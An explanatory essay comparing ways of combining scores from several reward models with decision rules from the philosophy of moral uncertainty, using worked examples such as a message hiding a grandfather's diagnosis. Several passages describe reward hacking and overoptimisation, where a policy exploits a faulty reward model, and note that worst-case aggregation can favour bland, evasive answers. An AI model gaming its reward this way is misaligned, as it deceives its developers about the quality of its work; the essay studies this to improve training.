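# Combining Reward Models in the Light of Theories of Moral Uncertainty

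## Reward models, moral uncertainty and the proposed match between them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. AI developers train chatbots to produce responses that score well. They often use several reward models at once, because any single one makes mistakes or because they care about several things, so they need a formula to combine the scores. Moral philosophers have worked on the similar problem of how a person should act when several moral theories they find credible conflict. Some researchers have proposed treating the two problems as one. Each moral theory would correspond to a reward model, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty would become a rule for combining scores.

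### From pairwise choices to a trained model

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Reward modelling starts from such choices. Raters (people, or often other language models) see a prompt with two responses and pick one. The developer then takes a language model, adds a small output layer so that it produces a number, and adjusts it until the difference between two scores predicts which response the raters picked. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard formula, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry:

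$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split among raters. If they differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all the comparisons. The loss on a single comparison is about 0.05 if the model gave the chosen response a probability of 95%, and about 3 if it gave 5%, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which causes problems when scores from different models are combined in one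 formula.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the chatbot write responses, scores them, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The chatbot being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

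A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up far from the sensible text it began with, so developers add a charge for drifting from the starting model. The objective is then

$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average score} \; - \; \tau \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\tau$ the size of the charge. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the responses that the policy produces, and average the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical. Lambert reports that most implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

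The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start from this known form in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2. With $\tau = 1$, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other; with $\tau = 4$, only about 1.6 times. The sizes of the score differences therefore matter in reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-n needs only a ranking of the responses.

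Best-of-n also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 8.4 for 12,500. Researchers therefore use KL divergence as a rough gauge of how hard someone has optimised, although it grows very differently under the two methods.

### Overoptimisation, and why developers use several models

A reward model approximates human judgement only up to a point. As a policy learns to score well, its true quality usually improves for a while, but it can then fall even as the learned score keeps rising. This later stage is called overoptimisation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly the same terms. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score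 well without helping anyone, and rare strings of text that happen to raise the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against the small models while watching the gold score. For best-of-n the change in the gold score fitted a simple curve:

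$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ constants that depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. By $d = a/b$ all the gain has gone, and the small model's own score is still climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then checked it at 60,000, where it still held. The evidence is strong for their set-up, with the obvious reservation that a gold reward model is not a person.

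Developers still have to plan around policies exploiting learned reward models. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts the stage that uses such a model last, which gives the policy less time to exploit it.

Another defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If one member wrongly gives a high score to some odd kind of response, the others may not make the same mistake. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five members with the same training data and settings. The members differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data.

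Reward models that differ only in their random seeds largely agree on familiar data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data was almost the same. On one summarisation task, the smallest models averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from a group with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The comparisons in the training data did not determine how to score the responses that optimisation finds.

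The practice has spread beyond chatbots. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a list-ranking system that combines reward models with different starting values and lowers the score of any list on which they disagree. The paper notes that this method does not correct a bias that all the models share.

A developer may also use more than one score because they want responses to have several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and score each separately. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for instance, merges a score from a checklist, a score for the response as a whole and an automatic check by code. Scores like these can differ without any of them being mistaken, because they measure different things, so the engineering problem of combining them begins to resemble a problem in ethics.

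### Moral uncertainty

In *Moral Uncertainty*, the standard book on the subject, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish uncertainty about morality from uncertainty about the facts. Their first example is Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in each case, she may not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

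*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller example. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her belief among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs, but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts clams as well. No Pork is a deontological (rule-based) view that forbids eating pork under any circumstances. The three welfare views permit only the dish with the best total result.

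| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Kira's belief that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

If she follows the view she believes most (My Favourite Theory), she orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible (My Favourite Option), she orders the linguine. Neither rule depends on how much is at stake. Under Human Welfare, the choice makes a small difference to the pleasure of one meal, while under the other views it may involve the slaughter of creatures that matter morally or the breach of an absolute prohibition.

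Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take the stakes into account. For each dish, Kira multiplies the strength of each view's support by her degree of belief in that view, then adds up the results. Newberry and Ord give no numbers for this calculation, but they think the rule would plausibly select the lentil curry, the dish least likely to be permissible. The three rules can therefore lead Kira to three different dishes from the same beliefs.

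In the literature on moral uncertainty, credence is a person's degree of belief in a theory, between 0 and 1, and their credences over rival theories sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. MacAskill and colleagues don't require it to be a number, since some theories only rank the options and others leave some pairs unranked. They also allow a "theory" to be a single moral consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, rather than a complete ethical system. This makes the comparison with AI much stronger, because a reward model that scores honesty is much more like a single consideration than like utilitarianism.

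### The match

Moral theories that supply numbers formally resemble reward models. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, define a moral theory as a function that assigns a real number to each available action. Similarly, for a given prompt, a reward model assigns a real number to each response.

| Moral uncertainty | Reward modelling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Response to a prompt | A draft message |
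| Moral theory or consideration | Member of the ensemble | A model that scores honesty |
| Choiceworthiness | Score | −2 |
| Credence | Weight | 1/3 |
| Decision rule | Aggregation rule | Take the average |

The idea has precedents. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, treated each theory's choiceworthiness function as a reward function and trained agents in small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The simplest reward they considered was the sum of the theories' rewards, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) proposed combining models built on different ethical theories, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explained the analogy behind the weighted sum, in which credence corresponds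 to probability and choiceworthiness to utility. Szabo and Modgil describe a pipeline in which developers collect people's ethical preferences, infer reward functions from them, and use the combined result as an AI agent's reward function.

These works disagree about one row of the table, the one for credences, though none of them emphasizes the disagreement. For Ecoffet and Lehman, a credence is how far the agent, or its designer, believes a theory, and they suggest setting it from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey. Szabo and Modgil use it mainly for the share of a population that endorses the theory. In an ensemble whose members differ only by random seed, the weights are usually equal because the developer has no grounds to trust one seed over another. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the justification for the weights may not carry over from one case to another.

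On the engineering side, Coste and colleagues compared three aggregation rules that have since become the usual starting point. Write $R_i$ for the score from member $i$ of an ensemble of $k$ members. The mean rule averages the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

Unequal weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 can replace the factor $1/k$. If the weights are credences and the scores are choiceworthiness values, the weighted average is the expected choiceworthiness that Kira maximises.

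The worst-case rule takes the lowest score:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

Its philosophical counterpart is maximin, the rule that judges each option by the worst evaluation it receives. The formula has no weights, so a low evaluation from a theory with a credence of 1% counts as much against an option as the same evaluation from a theory with a credence of 90%.

The variance penalty starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple of the disagreement among the members:

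$$R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$. At zero the rule is the mean, and larger values penalize disagreement more. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum by $k-1$ instead of $k$, a common convention when estimating a variance from a sample. With three members, this raises the penalty by 50%, which can change the outcome in a close case.

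### One request, three responses

An invented example shows how far the rules can differ. A user asks an AI model to write a message to their grandfather that hides a diagnosis the rest of the family knows about. The model produces three candidates. Response A is the message as requested. Response B is a gentle message that leaves out the diagnosis but says nothing false. Response C contains general advice about talking to relatives who are ill, instead of a message.

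Three equally weighted members score the responses. One scores the grandfather's comfort, another the user's wishes, and another honesty.

| Response | Comfort | User's wishes | Honesty | Mean | Lowest score | Variance | Mean minus 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hides the diagnosis | 9 | 8 | −2 | **5** | −2 | 24.67 | −1.17 |
| B: omits it, says nothing false | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 | **3.33** |
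| C: general advice only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 0 | 3 |

The mean rule picks A, because high marks for comfort and obedience outweigh the low mark for honesty. The worst-case rule picks C, which pleases nobody much and has no score below 3. The variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$ picks B: its mean is a little lower than A's, but A loses more than six points to disagreement and B less than one. (Dividing by $k-1$ would leave B and C tied at 3.)

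With best-of-n, the user would receive the winning response. Reinforcement learning would instead change the probability of all three. Suppose that they were equally likely at the start, that no others were possible, and that $\tau = 1$. Training to the optimum under the mean rule would give A a probability of 67%, B 24% and C 9%. The worst-case rule would give A 0.5%, B 27% and C 73%, and the variance penalty would give A 0.6%, B 58% and C 41%. The penalty and the worst-case rule pick different winners here, but both reduce the probability of A, the deceptive message, to below 1%.

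The same nine numbers could have come from an ensemble of three reward models trained on the same comparisons to score overall quality, differing only in random seed. Every formula above would return the same result. But if A has a single overall quality, its scores of 9, 8 and −2 cannot all be correct. Either two models have overrated the response or one has badly underrated it, and a developer would want to find out which. When the models score comfort, the user's wishes and honesty instead, all three scores may be correct, because the message would satisfy the user and comfort the grandfather but also deceive him.

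## The case for averaging: maximising expected choiceworthiness

With equal weights, the mean rule picked the message that hides the diagnosis from the grandfather. MacAskill and colleagues give the fullest philosophical defence of choosing this way. They hold that when moral theories give numbers on a common scale, a person should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the mean rule with credences as the weights. A common scale is a demanding condition, and learned scores may not meet it.

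### Moral doubt as ordinary doubt

The argument starts from cases where only the facts are in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells one from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give a patient with a skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a value of 100, relief 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0, and drug A has an expected value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other two would work better.

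MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from other uncertainty. We can divide propositions into those about biology and the rest, but the division doesn't change how anyone should act on uncertainty about them. We can also assign a probability to a moral theory even if it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. So is the claim that the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7, yet somebody who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

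In their most persuasive example, Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt comes from missing facts about what chickens can experience or from uncertainty about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to eat, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

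This argument supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it does not quite establish that scores should be combined by a plain average. Some decision theorists think a rational person may be more averse to risk than expected value allows. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this view, and say that if it is right for factual uncertainty, its counterpart is right for moral uncertainty. A developer could therefore agree with them about Sophie and still give low scores more influence than the mean does.

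### Following one theory, or the likeliest option

A developer who applied My Favourite Theory would keep the reward model with the greatest weight and ignore the others. This has the advantage of needing no common scale, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a view that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and splits her 60% evenly between them. Both versions still require the killing, but each has only 30% of her credence, so under My Favourite Theory she should now follow the view that forbids it.

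Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem, because two theories with 30% credence each and the same choiceworthiness values contribute exactly as much as one theory with 60%. An ensemble avoids it only if the developer splits the weights in the same way. The plain mean gives each of $k$ members a weight of $1/k$, however many of them are near-copies. If a developer adds an exact copy of the honesty model to the grandfather example, the averages become 3.25 for A, 3.5 for B and 3 for C. B now wins, although the ensemble contains no new information.

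Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose to count two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. The versions disagree only in rare situations, and all 98 favour the more equal of the two distributions she can choose between. Yet on this way of counting, her favourite theory is utilitarianism. Reward models that differ only in random seed would also count as separate theories, because any two of them will rank some pair of responses differently.

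My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by adding up the credence in the models that rank each option first. In the grandfather example, A gets two thirds, since the comfort model and the user's-wishes model both rank it first, and C gets one third. But neither rule accounts for the stakes, as Kira's dinner showed. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, both rules choose an act that is gravely wrong according to a theory with 49% credence, because the alternative is slightly wrong according to a theory with 51%.

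Another of their cases has the same structure as Jill's, but the uncertainty is moral. Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. If extreme wrongness counts as −10 and slight wrongness as −1, the first two options have an expected choiceworthiness of −5 and the third −1. She should take the third, even though she knows it is wrong on either view. No rule that always follows some theory's first choice can recommend it. Response B is the same sort of option, since no member ranks it first, and it won as soon as the second honesty model brought the total weight on honesty to a half.

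### Agreement among the members, and what the sum rewards

A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies the Pareto condition: if every member scores one response at least as high as another, and some member scores it higher, then its weighted sum is higher too. In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) argue that something close to the converse is true, using a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each theory ranks gambles by the expected value of some numerical function, and that the person deciding does so too. Suppose also that the person ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every theory does. Then the person's function must equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with no negative weights.

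It matters that the theorem is about gambles, because the worst-case rule satisfies the Pareto condition for single responses but can violate it for mixtures. For example, two members might score one response at 10 and 0, a second at 0 and 10, and a third at 4 and 4. A coin toss between the first two responses has an average score of 5 for each member, so both prefer the toss to the third response. A developer who scores each response by its minimum gets 0 for the toss and 4 for the third response, and so prefers the third. Such cases can arise in training because a policy is a probability distribution over responses.

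The theorem requires the weights to stay the same from one decision to the next, but it doesn't determine what they are. My Favourite Theory meets the theorem's conditions, with a weight of 1 on one theory and 0 on all the others. Hänni and Popper point out that anyone who is free to rescale the theories can present any such weighted sum as expected choiceworthiness. So the theorem supports adding, but using credences as the weights needs a separate argument.

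When three members have constant, equal weights, a response that loses a point on honesty still scores higher overall if it gains more than a point on comfort. This holds whether its honesty score is 8 or −20. Training therefore favours decisive answers that most members score highly, even if one member scores them very low. A safe answer like C, which every member scores 3, wins only when no other answer averages more than 3.

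### Fanaticism

If stakes count without limit, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine a decision by assigning enormous stakes to it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) begins with a seemingly harmless case, in which someone with one third of their credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism could lie to avoid a moment of awkwardness. The Kantian view assigns 10 to telling the truth and −100 to lying, while utilitarianism assigns 1 to telling the truth and 2 to lying. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying has −32, so the person should tell the truth. But on these numbers, telling the truth would still score higher if their credence in the Kantian view were only 1%. If that view assigned −1,000,000 to lying, a credence of about one in a million would be enough.

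The same thing can happen in the grandfather example. Give the honesty model a weight of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. With the original scores, A averages 8.4, B 5.0 and C 3.0. Now change the honesty model's score for A from −2 to −1000:

$$0.495 \times 9 + 0.495 \times 8 + 0.01 \times (-1000) \approx -1.6$$

B wins, with its score still at about 5.0. A member with a hundredth of the weight has reversed the result, and any score below about −345 from that member would have done the same.

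Many people would welcome that outcome, because A is deceptive. But suppose instead that the honesty model is faulty and gives +1000 to a meaningless reply that the other two models score at 0. That reply averages 10, which beats A's original 8.4, and with equal weights it would average 333. This is the structure of reward hacking through a single model, where optimisation finds a response that the model wildly overrates and the error carries through to the average.

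Scores of this size are possible in principle because the Bradley-Terry formula, as Lambert presents it, leaves scores unbounded, and training does little to limit them. Once the preferred response in a pair leads by 10, the loss on that comparison is about 0.00005, so widening the lead to 1,000 can reduce the loss by no more than that. The raters' choices therefore contain almost no evidence about whether a lead should be 10 or 1,000. This makes a reward model's score of −1000 more likely to be an accident of extrapolation, unlike a moral theory's score of −1000 for lying, which expresses a view about how bad lying is.

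Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. A theory can represent an absolute prohibition by giving the forbidden act a choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and then any credence in the prohibition, however small, is enough to rule the act out. But for most options, a person should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which the option is infinitely right. The expected value is then undefined, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks" the rule. Developers would face this problem only if they coded infinite rewards or penalties by hand.

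### Accept the verdict, bound the scores or drop the rule

MacAskill and colleagues mostly accept that the problem exists but deny that it is specific to ethics. Expected value has the same problem with uncertainty about facts, because nobody should give zero credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. They also think that maximising expected choiceworthiness gives sensible answers in less extreme cases. One example is Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as letting a child drown. By their rough estimate, the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, the stakes if he is wrong. Somebody with 10% credence in the argument should then give the money away, while somebody with less than 1% may keep it.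 A forum post from December 2025, *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, goes much further and argues that a person should act like a fanatic even if they give fanaticism a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right.

If the −1000 reflects a considered judgement about deception, it is reasonable to accept the verdict. But accepting the verdict does not help with the junk reply, which nobody believes to be good.

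Another option is to limit every theory's numbers to a fixed range. Baker argues that this fails in ethics because some credible theories are unbounded. On one such theory, each additional good life makes the world better by the same amount. Replacing it with a bounded version only adds a rival theory, and the unbounded one still dominates the sum unless it has zero credence. MacAskill and colleagues add that bounded theories give bizarre advice near the bound. These objections have much less force against a developer. Learned scores are estimates from limited data, and a developer who thinks the extreme ones are meaningless may cut them off. But if the developer caps every score between −10 and 10, a reward model with a weight of 0.01 can change the difference between two responses' combined scores by at most 0.2, even when its extreme score is a justified warning rather than an error.

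Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a less arbitrary bound. For each member they pick a reference score that stands for a good enough response to the prompt. They then add up

$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each $\sigma$ term is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on that quality. If judgements on different qualities are independent, the sum of the logarithms of these terms is the log probability that the response is preferred on all of them. Each logarithm levels off at zero when the response scores far above the reference and falls linearly when it scores far below.

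The table shows the results of applying three rules to the grandfather example. The weighted mean and the capped mean use the weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The log-sigmoid sum is unweighted, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and uses C's score of 3 as the reference for every member.

| Response | Comfort, wishes, honesty | Weighted mean | Capped at ±10 | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 9, 8, −2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | −5.0 |
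| A, extreme honesty score | 9, 8, −1000 | −1.6 | 8.3 | −1003.0 |
| B | 6, 4, 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1.7 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.1 |
| Junk | 0, 0, 1000 | 10.0 | 0.1 | −6.1 |

The log-sigmoid sum rules out the junk response, because a score of 1000 is worth hardly more than a score of 10. It doesn't limit the effect of a score of −1000, so one faulty reward model could still cause a good response to be rejected. A now loses even with its original scores, since its surplus on comfort counts for almost nothing and its shortfall on honesty counts nearly in full. This makes the method closer to the worst-case rule than to an average. The probabilistic reading fails for reward models that differ only in random seed, because their judgements of the same quality are far from independent.

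Wang and colleagues show the difference with two responses. Raters would prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and the second 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same sum of raw scores. After reinforcement learning on the transformed scores with $\tau = 1$, the probability of the first relative to the second would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

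They tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, with one 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality. A response won if a larger reward model, not used in that training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with the best weights they could find. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Its lead was largest far from the starting model, where the raw sum had begun to produce reward hacking. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so this test could not have revealed a flaw in that data. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than the raw score, as one would expect of scores with no natural zero.

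Baker prefers to drop the rule, concluding that expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible than rivals that avoid fanaticism. Some philosophers count bargaining between theories among those rivals. One can also keep the sum and change its inputs. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, in which case they have no magnitudes that could swamp those of other theories. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that people ask how much they would want an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. A developer could do something similar by deciding how much each member's verdict should matter before looking at the size of its scores.

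### Experiments with language models

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Masashi Takeshita and two colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa separately on three sets of examples, labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They weighted the three resulting models equally because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for the corresponding families of theory (32%, 31% and 37%). On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the single models and 50% for guessing. Three doctoral students in philosophy then judged 16 pairs of actions. The combination matched their views on 14 pairs. Delphi, a model trained directly on everyday moral judgements, matched them on 13, but the difference is too small to mean much.

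Averaging several imperfect predictors of the same target usually improves accuracy, as it did here. The gain provides little evidence about real conflicts between theories, because the tests contained no moral dilemmas. Takeshita and colleagues also largely removed the stakes from the calculation by dividing each model's scores, before adding them, by their standard deviation across the options in the choice. With only two options, this gives every model the same gap between its scores. For the students' 16 pairs, the method therefore amounted to a majority vote among three models, ties aside.

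In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used such judgements to train agents. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to take consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice perspectives in turn. For each perspective, the model divided one unit of belief among the available actions, and a formula merged the five sets of beliefs into a reward. In one task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk, and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road should rescue stranded grandmothers and avoid collisions.

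This study used the plain mean only as a baseline, along with a majority vote and a rule that takes the highest belief. The main method comes from research on combining sensor readings and gives less weight to a perspective that diverges from the others. Over 50 episodes per method, it did best on most of the ethical goals, but not on the number of lane changes. A hand-written reward did better on the milk task, partly because GPT-4o-mini sometimes moved the robot onto a sleeping baby it had just identified.

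Even the plain mean in this experiment is a weak test of expected choiceworthiness, because the belief assigned to an action cannot fall below 0, however catastrophic the action would be from a given perspective. This makes fanaticism impossible, but it also means that the mean does not distinguish a catastrophe from a slightly inferior choice.

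## The case for caution: the worst case and the veto

Averaging lets a high score from one member make up for a low score from another. To prevent this, a developer can use the worst-case rule, which gives each response the lowest score it receives from any member, or a veto, which rejects any response that a chosen member scores below a set level. Both are cautious, but in the grandfather example the worst-case rule picks C, the general advice, while a veto on dishonesty picks B, the message that leaves out the diagnosis but says nothing false.

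### Maximin across moral theories

Maximin looks at the lowest score any moral theory gives each option and chooses the option for which that score is highest. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) applies it, with its own illustrative numbers, to a government that is deciding on a COVID-19 lockdown and has some credence in each of three ethical views.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarianism (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness | Lowest score |
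|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | **10** |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | **31** | 0 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to a full lockdown, while maximin leads to no lockdown. Maximin guards against low moral scores, and the lowest ones here come from the libertarian objection to restricting people's freedom. It therefore rejects the full lockdown that many people would call the cautious choice in a pandemic.

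Van de Poel sees one advantage in maximin. He thinks that a government imposing risks on others should be able to give moral reasons for its decision, and that a calculation of expected choiceworthiness doesn't supply any. A government that follows maximin can at least name the serious objection it wanted to avoid. He still rejects the rule because it ignores credence, so a view with a credence of 0.2 can determine the choice, and because it assumes that a 5 from one theory means the same as a 5 from another.

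Maximin has little support elsewhere in the literature on moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* describes it as an inferior alternative to expected choiceworthiness, citing a 2017 paper by Bogosian on moral uncertainty in machines. Hänni and Popper's argument from Harsanyi's theorem also counts against maximin, since a minimum is not a weighted sum.

### When the lowest score is a good guide

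Maximin is easier to defend when a harm would be irreversible and nobody has good grounds for assigning credences. Suppose an AI agent is about to delete the only copy of somebody's files. If it wrongly holds back, the user can repeat the instruction, but if it wrongly goes ahead, the files are gone. Similarly, under one of the principles van de Poel lists for acceptable risk, imposing a risk is more acceptable if people could reverse, repair or compensate for the damage. Maximin also avoids the problem of counting theories, since adding an exact copy of a member can't change the minimum.

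Learned scores provide another reason for using the worst-case rule, which has to do with error. Coste and colleagues point out that the rule prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. If $R^*$ is the true quality of response $y$ and member $j$ does not overrate it, then

$$\min_i R_i(y) \;\le\; R_j(y) \;\le\; R^*(y).$$

The faulty honesty model scored the meaningless reply at 1000 and the other two models scored it at 0, so the reply gets 0. The member that gets it right can differ from one response to the next. If each of five members had a 20% chance of overrating a given response, independently of the others, all five would overrate it about once in 3,000 cases. Members trained on the same data are far from independent, and the rule doesn't protect against an error they all share.

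### One low score is enough

The rule is less reliable when members underrate responses instead of overrating them. If each of the five had a 20% chance of badly underrating a good response, at least one would do so 67% of the time. A single mistaken score of −1000 is enough to rule out a response, whatever scores the other members give it.

Adding a member can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Suppose the members' scores for a response follow a bell curve around its true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest of two scores is 0.56 below the true quality, the lowest of five is 1.16 below, and the lowest of 25 is 1.97 below. This gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so it is largest for the responses on which members disagree most. Taking the minimum can therefore change how responses rank, which it would not do if the gap were the same for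 all of them.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* illustrates how maximin ignores credence with the example of a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Each option's lowest score comes from the deontological theory, so under maximin the robot goes right.

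The paper proves that, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add a theory that determines the ranking under maximin, however small its credence. Expected choiceworthiness has the same defect, and it also sends the robot to the right. But under maximin, only pessimistic theories can determine the ranking this way. If the deontological theory instead gave the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000, the robot would go left under maximin, as the utilitarian theory recommends. The averages would be about 9 for the left and 18 for the right, so expected choiceworthiness would still send it right.

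To remedy this, the paper proposes discarding the most extreme scores before averaging, or using the credence-weighted median. No theory with less than half the credence can dominate the median in this way. But the medians in the grandfather example are 8 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the deceptive message wins again. Discarding outliers protects against a faulty honesty model by removing its low scores, but it also removes those scores when they are correct.

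### Why a minimum can favour bland answers

Under the worst-case rule, a response's overall score rises only if its lowest score rises. C scores 3 on everything, so raising its comfort score to 9 would leave its overall score at 3. Training with this rule encourages a policy to avoid anything that even one member might score low, and giving general advice is a fairly safe way to do that.
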